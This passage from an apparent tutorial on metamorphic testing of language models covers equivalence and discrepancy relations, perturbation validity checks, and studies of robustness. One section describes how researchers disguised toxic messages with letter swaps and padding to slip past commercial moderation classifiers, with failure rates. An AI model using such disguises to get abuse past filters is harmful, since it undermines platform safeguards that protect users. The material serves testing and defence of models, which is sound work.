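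Some perturbations are usable only with a restriction. For example, removing random sentences from a review may or may not change its overall sentiment. Two entries in the catalogue avoid this problem by specifying which sentences to remove. The label should change if the tester removes every sentence whose sentiment matches that of the whole review, and stay the same if the tester removes every sentence whose sentiment doesn't match. Both entries require sentiment labels for the sentences before the tester can write the follow-up input.

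### Why the sources differ on replacing sentences

METAL labels sentence replacement as "altering", yet the catalogue lists the same perturbation under equivalence and cites METAL as its source. METAL justifies the label by arguing that putting filler such as "Lorem ipsum" into a text should affect it more than removing sentences does. This argument only ranks the two perturbations and doesn't establish that the right answer changes.

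The equivalence entry probably comes from how METAL was set up. METAL made sentence-level changes only to its longer texts, which it used for summarisation and information retrieval (here, listing the ten most relevant pieces of information in a text). For robustness on those two tasks, METAL provides only the distance template, which requires the outputs to be close. Hyun and colleagues seem to have labelled the perturbation as altering but tested it as preserving.

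One problem with this explanation is that the catalogue lists antonym replacement under difference for the same two tasks, so its compilers didn't simply copy the template. Another is that *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025), a follow-up to METAL, says METAL used "≠" for altering perturbations. The follow-up also describes sentence removal as altering, although METAL's own table lists it as preserving.

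Neither label can be right for every article. A five-sentence summary of an election report should hardly change if filler replaces a bystander's comment, but it has to change if filler replaces the sentence that names the winner. A list of ten facts is even more sensitive, because many of the sentences in METAL's short articles would have supplied an item. Hyun and colleagues found sentence replacement highly effective for testing retrieval, but a model that correctly dropped a fact the replacement had removed could have contributed to that result. Testers using this perturbation should first decide which sentences it may replace.

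### How strong the change is

METAL reports a violation in which deleting seven of the 24 letters in "Nothing - All good for purpose." produced "Nohin! All od fr purpe". Two years later, Hyun and colleagues used almost the same damaged text as an example of a "false-error" test that makes the results less trustworthy. In their illustration, the damaged text has a similarity score of 0.11, compared with 0.87 for a milder version, "Nohting! - All god for purpoes".

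The later judgement is better, since "negative" is not a clear mistake for a text this damaged. The milder version isn't perfect either, since "good" has lost a letter and become "god". Both versions contain an exclamation mark that is missing from the printed original, which deleting or swapping letters cannot add. This could matter because, under another entry in the catalogue, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment.

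It is tempting to reason that if deleting one letter is harmless, deleting several must be too:

g(P(P(x))) = g(P(x)) = g(x)

This argument fails because P preserves the right answer only for texts in X, which are ordinary readable reviews, and P(x) may no longer be one. The argument would also imply that a tester could delete the whole review without changing its sentiment. The definition of P therefore has to include a maximum strength, which should depend on the length of the text. Three swaps are barely noticeable in a thirty-word sentence but can damage most of a five-word one.

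The position of the change matters too. Cho and colleagues give the example of a perturbation that misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?" It changed only one word, but that word specified which fact about Chile the model had to look up.

Combining perturbations can make it harder to know whether the right answer changes. If P changes the right answer and Q preserves it, then Q(P(x)) should have a different answer from x. But two altering perturbations can cancel out. "A good kettle" becomes "a bad kettle" and then "not a bad kettle", which is mild praise again. In their 2025 study, Hyun and colleagues chained up to four perturbations and could not tell from the labels whether a mixed chain should use "=" or "≠". They measured how similar the original and perturbed texts were and treated the chain as whichever kind it resembled more. Similarity is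 a weak guide to the right answer, since replacing "good" with "bad" can change the answer while leaving nearly all of the text intact.

### Perturbation by code and by language model

Code is the obvious choice for swapping letters, adding spaces or appending a sentence from a list. It is fast, and with a fixed random seed it makes the same changes every time. But a simple function can't check whether a synonym fits its context. One of METAL's bad perturbations turned "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" into "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" Hyun and colleagues mention it while discussing perturbations written by language models, but it looks more like thesaurus substitution, because "dead body" is a synonym for one sense of "body".

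Cho and colleagues used code for 15 of their 36 relations and the language model Hermes 2 for the other 21, mainly because a model usually writes grammatical text. They gave Hermes 2 a few worked examples of each change. They did not formally check its output beyond preliminary tests, and it had no random seed setting, so another run could produce different follow-up inputs. Judging by which relations it handled, Hermes 2 produced "apitpul". It was also one of the three models under test, which could have biased the results.

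In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) compared the two methods more directly. They tested small models trained to classify film reviews, news articles and reports from software users. Some perturbations removed or weakened a word, often the one that most influenced the model's answer. Others inserted a misleading word. Either simple code or the language model gpt-oss-20b made each change, and crowd workers judged a sample of the results.

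| Change | Made by | Right label kept | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or weaken a word | Language model | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| Delete a word | Code | 73.7% | 43.5% |
| Work a misleading word into the text | Language model | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Put a misleading word at the start | Code | 81.1% | 42.1% |
| Put a misleading word in a random place | Code | 81.0% | 21.7% |

The language model wrote much more fluent text than code did in both cases. It kept the right label more often when removing words, but slightly less often when inserting them. A model that works "terrible" smoothly into a review is more likely to make the review negative than code that just puts the word in front of it. The language model was also slower, taking 4.71 seconds per text including the checks, compared with 0.22 for code.

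These results support using a language model for paraphrases, synonyms and other changes that depend on context, but not for typing errors, where fluency doesn't matter and the tester needs to control exactly how many letters change.

### Checking the perturbed texts

The most direct check is to have people do the task on the perturbed text, which measures g(P(x)). Huang and colleagues did this for their 500 texts, with three workers for each question, and also had the workers rate how natural the text was, how well it kept the original meaning and how hard the task was. The study cost £300, or 60 pence a text. That is cheap for a sample but not for the hundreds of thousands of tests in a large run, so researchers have built automatic checks.

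METAL's check converts both texts into vectors and measures their similarity. It treats a score of 0.98 or more as no change and sets it to zero. Hyun and colleagues average the scores over all the texts for each relation and use the result to rank relations by effectiveness, but they leave the bad tests in the results.

A basic weakness of similarity scores for whole texts is that when one word in twenty changes, the other nineteen keep the score high. Comparing only the changed words doesn't solve the problem, because words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts and so can have similar vectors. Huang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.846 between the vectors for "reject" and "accept".

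AEON compares the two texts as a whole and also compares a window of about five words or word pieces around each place where they differ. The final score weights the similarity of the whole texts at 0.7, the average similarity of the windows at 0.2 and the similarity of the least similar window at 0.1. When "powerful" became "terrible" in a film review, the score was 0.58, below the cut-off of 0.87 for sentiment. The cut-offs for inference and for matching questions are higher, at 0.90 and 0.91, because a smaller change of meaning can change the right label in those tasks.

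AEON also scores naturalness by hiding each word in turn and using a language model to estimate how likely that word is in the gap. With both filters on, false alarms fell from 44% to 26% of the reported errors, but a tester would still waste about one in four investigations. The naturalness filter is unsuitable for testing typing errors, because it is designed to reject the unnatural text that those tests need.

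For relations that expect the answer to change, Huang and colleagues propose reversing the similarity filter, so that it rejects texts that are too similar. Their experiments don't cover this use, and the reversed filter seems likely to reject some of the best tests. Deleting "not", for example, is an excellent discrepancy test because it reverses the right answer while changing very little of the text.

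Chen and Besenk use a different check, which asks whether each text follows from the other. A small language model estimates the probability of entailment in both directions, and the lower of the two is the score:

M(x, P(x)) = min(Pr(x entails P(x)), Pr(P(x) entails x))

Checking both directions matters because a text that has lost half its content may still follow from the original, but the original doesn't follow from it. A second filter rejects a text if the change makes it much less predictable to the language model GPT-2, a sign of broken grammar.

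Human judges agreed that the original label was still correct for 94.7% of the texts that passed the entailment check. Without the check, the figure would have been about 82%. However, the check also rejected many valid texts, as the label was still correct for 66 of the 108 it rejected. The cut-off is also surprisingly low, at a probability of 0.08. In one of the paper's illustrations, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The new sentence scores 0.65, well above the cut-off, and also passes the grammar filter, although few readers would still consider it positive.

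The filters can change which perturbation looks best. When Chen and Besenk tested the small model DistilBERT on film reviews, using code to delete the most influential word changed DistilBERT's answer in 17.57% of cases, compared with 7.10% for the language model's edits. After filtering, the rates were 1.71% and 2.54%, so a tester who relied on the unfiltered rates would have picked the worse perturbation. The filter also rejects many valid texts, so the drop doesn't mean that nine tenths of the failures from deletion were false.

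In LLMORPH, testers can also attach conditions to the inputs and outputs of individual relations, and the tool marks a test as invalid if the conditions don't hold. These conditions do in code what the "assuming that" slot does in the 2017 template.

*SANE* (2026), a method for testing language models that score other texts, divides validity into three questions. Does the relation fit what the model is supposed to do? Does the new text really carry out the perturbation? Does the expected relation apply to this particular text? A test is valid only if all three answers are yes, so its probability of being valid is a product:

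Pr(valid) = Pr(fits) × Pr(carried out, given that it fits) × Pr(applies, given both)

If each of the three factors is 90%, only 73% of the tests are valid. The unexplained exclamation mark in "Nohin!" is a problem with the second factor, and "Is Paris in France?" is a problem with the third. The tester could not tell from a similarity score which factor to fix.

### Choosing a template

A tester can put all this together in five steps:

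1. Write down the prompt and the answers it allows.
2. Look for a text in X whose right answer changes under P. If a serious search finds none, use the equivalence template.
3. Look for a text in X whose right answer stays the same. If a serious search finds none, use the discrepancy template.
4. If both kinds exist, restrict the inputs or the perturbation until only one kind is left. If that's impossible, drop the perturbation.
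5. Make a sample of follow-up inputs, check that each carries out the intended change, and have someone do the task on both versions. Go back to step 4 if there are too many exceptions.

The sample in step 5 needs to be large. If 50 random pairs contain no exceptions, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence), which is enough to outnumber a strong model's real failures. If 300 pairs contain none, the upper limit falls to 1%.

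The table applies the steps to three perturbations. One task is to label a review as positive, negative or neutral, and the other is to answer a general-knowledge question with yes or no.

| Perturbation | Task | Right answer changes | Right answer stays | Restriction | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring characters | Sentiment | "scared" → "sacred" | "made" → "maed" | No swap may produce another real word | Equivalence |
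| Swap neighbouring characters | Yes/no | "Is 91 prime?" → "Is 19 prime?" | "Is Paris in France?" → "Is Paris in Frnace?" | The same, and no changes to numbers | Equivalence |
| Change the tense | Sentiment | "It works." → "It worked." | "The acting is superb." → "The acting was superb." | Film reviews only | Equivalence |
| Change the tense | Yes/no | "Is Pluto classed as a planet?" → "Was Pluto classed as a planet?" | "Is Paris in France?" → "Was Paris in France?" | Only questions about a status that has ended | Discrepancy |
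| Replace an adjective with its antonym | Sentiment | "a good kettle" → "a bad kettle" | "a small kettle" → "a large kettle" | The adjective must be the only word of praise or blame | Discrepancy |
| Replace an adjective with its antonym | Yes/no | "Is 7 odd?" → "Is 7 even?" | "Can tall people drive?" → "Can short people drive?" | Only questions of the form "Is A B?", where exactly one of the two adjectives must be true of A | Discrepancy |

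All six combinations need a restriction, including the letter swaps that METAL labels as preserving. With METAL's formulas, the tester has to write the restriction into the perturbation function or apply it when choosing the source inputs.

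## Equivalence relations, where the output should stay the same

The equivalence template requires the same output before and after the perturbation:

M(x, p) = M(P(x), p)

Hyun and colleagues call equivalence relations the most commonly used form, probably because they are easy to apply. A tester who swaps two letters in the input only has to assume that the correct answer stays the same, which is usually a safe assumption for many tasks at once. If the output should change instead, the tester needs a perturbation designed to change the answer to one particular task.

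Equivalence relations work best when the model outputs labels, because labels can be compared exactly and the comparison itself causes no false alarms. Any remaining false alarms come from perturbations that changed the right answer, texts with more than one defensible label, or random variation between runs.

### What violations and passes show

If the right answer is unchanged, a violation means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. More generally, if n texts share one right answer and the model's most common output for them occurs m times, at most m outputs can be right, so at least n − m are wrong.

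With two possible labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", a violation means that exactly one output is wrong. Both outputs can be wrong if there are three labels, for example when a premise entails a hypothesis but the model answers "neutral" and then "contradiction".

Over a whole test run, violations give a lower limit on the model's errors without any labelled data. Let e₁ be the share of source inputs that the model gets wrong, e₂ the share of follow-up inputs it gets wrong, and s the share of pairs in which it gets both wrong with the same label. For a task with two labels, the failure rate is

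v = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

Since v can't be larger than e₁ + e₂, a failure rate of 10% means that at least 5% of all outputs are wrong, provided every test is valid.

There is no matching upper limit, because the tester doesn't know s. A model that gets 10% of the texts wrong on each side could have a failure rate of 20% if it never gets both texts of a pair wrong, or 0% if it gets both wrong whenever it gets one wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe this weakness in tests for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model will pass if it repeats the same false statement however the tester words the question.

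When the correct answers are known, we can count how many passes are of this kind. Chan, Keung and Yang (2025), in *Effectiveness of symmetric metamorphic relations on validating the stability of code generation*, used known answers to separate correct from incorrect outputs among the passes of ten code-generating models. Five of the models never violated the relation about upper and lower case in the request, so that relation could not have revealed any wrong programs from them.

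### Three relations written out

The relations below share the typo relation's assumptions about M (valid labels and repeatable answers), and each has an assumption of its own.

> *Synonym-sentiment.* In this sentiment analysis test, p is a prompt to classify a film review as "positive", "neutral" or "negative", and A replaces one adjective in the review with a synonym. If x₂ = A(x₁) and the new adjective is as favourable or unfavourable as the old one in that sentence, then M(x₂, p) = M(x₁, p).

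> *Typo-toxicity.* In toxicity detection, S swaps two neighbouring letters in one word, and p asks for "toxic" or "not toxic". If x₂ = S(x₁), then M(x₂, p) = M(x₁, p), assuming that readers still recognise the word and that the swap doesn't produce a different one.

> *Paraphrase-inference.* In natural language inference, a is the premise, b is the hypothesis, and p is the instruction to answer "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". R paraphrases a sentence, and we assume that it neither adds nor removes information. If a₂ = R(a₁) and b₂ = R(b₁), then M(a₂, b₂, p) = M(a₁, b₁, p).

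| Relation | Source input | Follow-up input | Passing outputs | Failing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym-sentiment | The movie is good. | The movie is excellent. | positive, positive | positive, neutral |
| Typo-toxicity | You are an idiot. | You are an idoit. | toxic, toxic | toxic, not toxic |
| Paraphrase-inference | The dog is asleep on the sofa. / The dog is tired. | The dog is sleeping on the sofa. / The dog feels tired. | neutral, neutral | neutral, entailment |

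The film sentences come from Zheng and colleagues. The other texts and all the outputs are invented.

In each case the assumption can fail for texts that look similar. A thesaurus may list "simplistic" as a synonym for "simple", but swapping them turns mild praise of a plot into criticism. Replacing "good" with "excellent", like replacing "great" with "superb", is safe only when the labels are this coarse.

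Testers don't have to write such relations in code. *PromptOps* (Sontesadisai, Sae-Ngow and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which users assemble tests by visual programming and write the prompts, and the tool then generates the test cases. According to Zheng and colleagues, users can configure the perturbations and compare models in visual reports.

### Inputs with several parts

The inference relation above changes the premise and the hypothesis together. A tester could also change only one of them, which gives three different tests of the same source input:

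- M(a, b, p) = M(P(a), b, p)
- M(a, b, p) = M(a, P(b), p)
- M(a, b, p) = M(P(a), P(b), p)

Cho and colleagues distinguish these three cases. Their catalogue has separate entries for swapping letters in a dialogue system's persona (the description of the character it plays), in the user's input, and in both. An input with k parts allows 2ᵏ − 1 tests for each perturbation. These tests can all reuse the same source output, so the three inference tests need four calls to the model rather than six.

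The extra tests help to locate a fault. In the flute test on GPT-4, the researchers paraphrased both sentences, so the violation alone doesn't show which paraphrase caused the change, but the two other tests could.

Tests that change the premise and tests that change the hypothesis also reveal different faults. A model that guessed from the hypothesis alone would pass every test that changed only the premise, but it could still fail when the hypothesis changed.

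However, a perturbation that preserves the correct label when applied to both parts may change it when applied to only one. For example, the premise "Tom is playing the flute" entails the hypothesis "Tom is playing an instrument".

| Perturbation | Premise only | Hypothesis only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters in the last word | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Replace "Tom" with "someone" | Neutral | Entailment | Entailment |
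| Replace "Tom" with "Anna" | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |

Replacing a name with another name is a sound equivalence test only if the tester makes the same replacement in both the premise and the hypothesis. The effect of replacing a name with "someone" also depends on the original label. If the premise is "Tom is asleep" and the hypothesis is "Tom is awake", changing the hypothesis to "Someone is awake" turns a contradiction into neutral. A tester with unlabelled sentences can't restrict the test to pairs with the right label, so it is better to drop the "someone" replacement.

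### Content moderation software

Moderation software detects abuse, spam and pornography so that a platform can block them. Equivalence relations are well suited to testing it because people deliberately disguise forbidden words. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) first studied these disguises. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from social media, a complaints forum and a shopping site. They judged 1,476 to be toxic and found deliberate disguises in 121 of these. From the disguises, the researchers derived eleven perturbations, which change characters or words or surround a toxic sentence with harmless ones. Each relation requires the label to stay the same after the perturbation.

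Wang and colleagues used only toxic texts as source inputs and kept only those that the product under test had flagged. The first label is therefore known to be correct, so if the product does not flag the disguised version, the second label is wrong. But someone had to label the source texts, so the method loses part of its advantage.

The selection also leaves out errors that the software made on the original text. Baidu's product flagged only 280 of 1,000 spam messages, so its failure rate for spam excludes the 720 it missed. An equivalence test would have passed most of those if the disguised versions had also gone unflagged.

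With the most effective perturbations, failure rates reached 83.9% for Google's product, 82.5% for Huawei's and about 52% for Baidu's. Two academic models, both based on BERT, did worse, with rates of up to 91.2%. Other perturbations caused no failures in Baidu's or Huawei's product. Wang and colleagues think that commercial products have rules for cleaning up disguised text. All these systems are several years old, so the figures are out of date.

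Two annotators rated the toxicity of 1,100 disguised texts on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.51. At that average, at most about one rating in six could have been a 1 or a 2, so most of the violations were probably real. But the average covers all eleven perturbations, so one of them could still have made its texts harmless or unreadable.

The researchers also retrained a BERT model on its original data plus 300 disguised texts that had fooled it. The failure rate for letter swaps fell from 45.6% to 3.0%, and no perturbation had a rate above 5.9% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. The training texts and the tests used the same perturbations, so the improvement may not carry over to disguises people invent later.

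### Reworded opinion questions

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five newer models, though none is among today's strongest. A language model wrote 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each. One author checked the paraphrases by hand, and about 7% needed small corrections. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither", with the randomness setting at its minimum. Here the question is x, and the format instruction is the fixed prompt p.

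Their measure, the consistency rate, is the share of a question's paraphrases that receive the most common answer (m/n in the notation above), averaged over the questions. It was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner and about 90% for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

A model with a consistency rate of 91% can violate the equivalence relation on more than 9% of paraphrase pairs. For example, if it answers one of five paraphrases of a question differently from the rest, its consistency for that question is 80%, but four of the ten pairs violate the relation.

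These questions ask for opinions, so a mismatch can show at most that the model is inconsistent. If they had right answers, at least 9% of DeepSeek Reasoner's answers would be wrong. Some mismatches don't even show inconsistency. For example, one question asked whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase asked whether it would "be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden". A person could think free university is fair but oppose it because of the cost, so a model that answered "no" and then "yes" would not have contradicted itself.

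### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for the current generation of models. It is a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants made by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing a picture's layout.

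Kelly and colleagues state that the variants preserve the task and its difficulty but not necessarily the answer, so these variants don't form a set of equivalence relations. A judge model compares each response with a reference answer for that question, never with the response to another variant. A script that required equal answers within a family of variants would raise a false alarm wherever the correct answers differ.

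The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the responses to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct responses.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
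| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Most of the drop comes from requiring the model to pass four questions instead of one. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 93.8% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would pass 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of families, close to the actual 80.5%. Failing one question is therefore only a weak sign that the model will fail the others in the family.

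That is encouraging for equivalence testing, which misses errors when both outputs are wrong in the same way. For the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures in only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. If the variants had shared a right answer, comparing responses within those families would have exposed the wrong ones without reference answers. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Comparing the variants would have found that error, which comparing models with each other would often have missed.

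Kelly and colleagues kept an original question or a variant only if at least one model on a small panel had failed it, which limits how far their results generalize. The error rates are probably higher than for everyday questions of the same kind. Mistakes in visual perception also caused 73% of the wrong answers. In the 57 text-only families, the top nine models got all 16 responses right in 83% to 97% of cases.

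### Whether sameness rewards ignoring the input

A model that always gives the same label passes every equivalence test, regardless of the input. This doesn't change what a violation proves, but it means that a low failure rate on equivalence tests alone is not a reliable sign of quality or a sound goal for training.

The retrained BERT model illustrates the risk. All 300 added texts were toxic, as were all the source inputs in the tests, so a model that had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse would have passed. The model's accuracy on ordinary texts shows that it didn't simply flag everything, but ordinary texts are a poor check on how it handles misspelled harmless ones. A tester can check this with the same template by applying the same perturbations to harmless source texts. One suitable example from Wang and colleagues is a stray space that turns "Hello" into "Hell o", which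 should stay "not toxic".

Correcting for chance also helps. Alhetelah and Ahmad compared the answers to the original questions with the answers to their paraphrases using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers that match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, based on how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of the questions and "no" to the rest, both before and after paraphrasing. By chance, 82% of the answers would match (0.9² + 0.1²), so if 88% match, kappa is only 0.33. If the model always answers "yes", the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

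Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner had kappas between 0.64 and 0.67, but Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.31, despite high raw consistency. Those two also agreed with each other 92.9% of the time, as one would expect if both gave one answer to nearly everything. A low kappa doesn't prove a fault, because a good model will also have a high pₑ if "yes" is the reasonable answer to most of the questions.

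Chance correction can't catch a model that uses its input but relies on the wrong part of it. Current models sometimes do this. In 8% of the wrong responses in Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had been changed. Swapping two letters elsewhere in such a puzzle would probably produce the same wrong answer, so the model would pass the test. A sentiment classifier that called every long review negative and every short one positive would use both labels and have a kappa of 1 under letter swaps, because the swaps don't change a review's length. To catch it, a tester has to change the words that should decide the label and check that the label changes too.

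## Discrepancy relations, where the output should differ

The discrepancy template requires the model's output to change along with the text:

M(x, p) ≠ M(P(x), p)

A discrepancy relation suits perturbations that change the right answer, and it catches models whose output stays the same. Hyun and colleagues give the example of changing "he" to "she" in a question about a person's gender, which leaves the grammar intact but changes the answer. A classifier that judges reviews by their length fails this kind of test, because replacing "good" with "bad" shortens a review by only one letter and almost always leaves the label unchanged.

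Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a text "obstinate" if a small edit changes its correct label but not the model's output. Other researchers call this fault over-stability, undersensitivity or excessive invariance. Chen, Ji and Evans call a text "fickle" in the opposite case, where a harmless edit changes the output.

If two texts have different right answers, no single output can be right for both. A violation, where the model gives both texts the same output, therefore proves that at least one output is wrong, and with only two labels exactly one is. A pass is less informative because, with two labels, the outputs could be both right or both wrong. With more than two labels, it is also possible that only one is wrong.

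### Why a tester needs both templates

Here is how three classifiers that give reviews one to five stars would do on valid tests of each kind:

| Classifier | Equivalence tests passed | Discrepancy tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "three stars" | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses uniformly among the five ratings | 20% | 80% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% |

More generally, suppose a classifier picks label i with probability qᵢ, regardless of the text. On average it passes Σqᵢ² of the equivalence tests and 1 − Σqᵢ² of the discrepancy tests, so its two pass rates add up to 100%. Testers can compare a model's total with this baseline. A model that passes 90% of equivalence tests but only 15% of discrepancy tests has a total of 105%, barely better than a classifier that makes no use of the text.

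A tester can also combine the templates in one test, with a harmless perturbation E and a relevant one D:

M(x, p) = M(E(x), p) and M(x, p) ≠ M(D(x), p)

This takes three calls to the model instead of four. A classifier that picks labels regardless of the text passes with probability Σqᵢ²(1 − qᵢ). This is at most ¼, because each qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is at most ¼ and the qᵢ add up to 1. The constant classifier never passes, and the one that guesses among five ratings passes 16% of the time.

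### When "different" is too weak a requirement

Suppose a perturbation turns a five-star review into a one-star review. A model that lowers its rating from five stars to four passes the discrepancy test, although four stars is badly wrong. A model that rated every original review correctly and then picked one of the other four ratings at random for each changed review would pass every test, but only a quarter of its new ratings would be right.

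Zheng and colleagues describe metamorphic tests as changing the input in ways that should preserve "or predictably change" some property of the output. If the tester can predict the change, the relation should include it. The table shows how much harder this makes the test for the classifier that guesses among five ratings.

| Requirement | Example | Passed by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The rating differs | Replace praise with criticism | 80% |
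| The rating rises | Add a positive sentence | 40% |
| The rating is a particular one | Reverse every judgement, so that five stars become one and four become two | 20% |
| The rating rises at each of two steps | Add a positive sentence, then another | 8% |

The catalogue by Cho and colleagues contains relations of all these kinds. One of the best is for natural language inference, where negating the hypothesis should produce the opposite label. Entailment becomes contradiction, and contradiction becomes entailment. A neutral pair should stay neutral, since a premise that leaves open whether Tom is tired also leaves open whether he is not. With a for the premise and b for the hypothesis:

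M(a, not b, p) = opp(M(a, b, p))

Here opp swaps entailment and contradiction and leaves neutral unchanged. A plain "≠" would raise a false alarm on every neutral pair that the model handled correctly, which the stronger relation opp avoids. The tester must check that "not" negates the whole hypothesis. "Some dogs are not asleep" isn't the negation of "Some dogs are asleep", because both can be true.

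Directional relations have a problem at the ends of the scale, since a five-star review can't gain a star. The tester can leave such reviews out or accept an unchanged rating. Leaving them out is better, because accepting an unchanged rating lets the constant classifier pass again.

Other relations concern the order of several scores. For instance, if one review scores higher than another, adding a random sentence to both should not reverse their order. These relations are useful when the tester doesn't know what the scores should be.

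When the output has several parts, the relation can specify which part changes. In one catalogue entry, the tester removes a sentence from a paragraph, and the new output should be the old one minus what that sentence contributed. Suppose a model lists the people in an article as Anna, Ben and Carla, and the tester deletes the only sentence about Ben. The new list should be Anna and Carla. The answer "Dora" would satisfy "≠" but not this relation. Similarly, in relations for translation, the tester replaces an item in the source text, and only the words for that item may change in the translation.

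A stronger relation needs a stronger assumption. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a mixed review will probably lower the correct rating, but it's hard to say whether it should fall to two stars or three. The tester should use the strongest relation that is true of the texts, which here is that the rating should be lower.

### Antonyms, negations, keywords and names

Four perturbations are common in discrepancy tests. Each can also leave the right answer unchanged.

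| Perturbation | Right answer changes | Right answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | Two questions both ask for the "difference" between analog and digital systems, and in one of them the word becomes "sameness". They are no longer duplicates. | The premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", and "great" becomes "bad". It still entails "we should have some outdoor activities". |
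| Add a negation | "I want some coffee" → "I don't want some coffee" | "Is Paris in France?" → "Isn't Paris in France?" |
| Remove a keyword | "What is the capital city of Chile?" → "What is the city of Chile?" | "What is the capital city of Chile?" → "What is the capital of Chile?" |
| Swap an entity | "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" → "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?" | "Which continent is Chile in?" → "Which continent is Peru in?" |

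Both antonym examples come from Chen, Ji and Evans. In the weather example, the antonym is in a clause that doesn't affect the label, because the other clause already recommends going out. The "sameness" example is a real violation. A BERT model was 92.2% confident that the original questions were duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6% after the change.

To avoid invalid tests, the researchers attacked only question pairs whose correct label was "duplicate", since an antonym is unlikely to turn two unrelated questions into duplicates. That requires labelled data, but a tester can get the same protection by running the test only when the *model* answers "duplicate". If the model gives that answer both before and after the change, the violation proves an error, provided the antonym always turns true duplicates into non-duplicates. The second answer is wrong if the original pair was a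 duplicate, and the first is wrong if it wasn't. The same restriction makes some equivalence relations usable. For example, replacing "Tom" with "someone" in the hypothesis is a sound test if the tester runs it only on pairs that the model labels as entailment.

The catalogue lists added negation under "difference" for yes/no questions, but in English "Isn't Paris in France?" usually has the same answer as "Is Paris in France?" Asking "Is it true that Paris is not in France?" avoids this by putting the negation in a statement. The coffee order from *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) is a safer case, because bringing coffee is right for only one of the two messages.

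Removing a keyword often leaves a question with no single right answer. A good response to "What is the city of Chile?" might ask what the user means. That response differs from "Santiago", so the model passes, but so does a model that answers "Lima". If the prompt allows an answer such as "unclear", the tester can require that answer instead.

The expected effect of swapping names also depends on the task. If Anna is Ben's mother in the text and the question is how Anna is related to Ben, swapping the names in the question should change the answer from "mother" to "son". If Anna and Ben are married, the swap should leave the answer "married" unchanged. The catalogue has a separate relation for each case, so the tester has to know which kind of relationship the text describes.

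### Early evidence of unnoticed changes

Niu and Bansal tested two dialogue models on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They negated the first verb in each message or replaced a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall". They measured how well the technical terms in the model's reply matched those in a human's reply to the original message. This score should have fallen if the models had responded to the change, but it didn't change significantly for either model. For VHRED, the score for technical verbs was 5.94 on the original messages, 6.06 with negation and 5.85 with antonyms.

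The average similarity between VHRED's replies before and after negation was 0.69, where 1 means identical, so VHRED wasn't simply repeating itself. Replacing words with paraphrases should have changed the replies less, but the similarity was only 0.58. A literal "≠" test would have passed many of these replies, even though the wording changed for no good reason.

In another experiment, two copies of a system called DynoNet exchanged messages to find the one entry that their private lists had in common. They succeeded 94% of the time, and 95% of the time when Niu and Bansal replaced every word except entity names with random words. Negation and antonym tests would have been pointless here, since only the names affected the result.

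Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for failures more aggressively. Their BERT model was trained to answer questions about a supplied text or to reply that the text contains no answer. One text explained that the Spanish had renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

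They counted a case as a success only if the model's original answer became *more* probable:

Pr(answer | altered question) > Pr(answer | original question)

This is stricter than the discrepancy template, under which any repeated answer is a violation. Swapping names produced such a question for 54.7% of the originals, and swapping ordinary words could produce one for 95%.

Those figures are much higher than the failure rate of a single random test would be, because the search could try up to 7,680 altered questions for each original and needed only one to succeed. Even if each altered question had a 0.3% chance of success, 256 independent attempts would produce at least one success for about 54% of the originals. The results show that someone looking for failures could find them easily, which matters for security, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into one.

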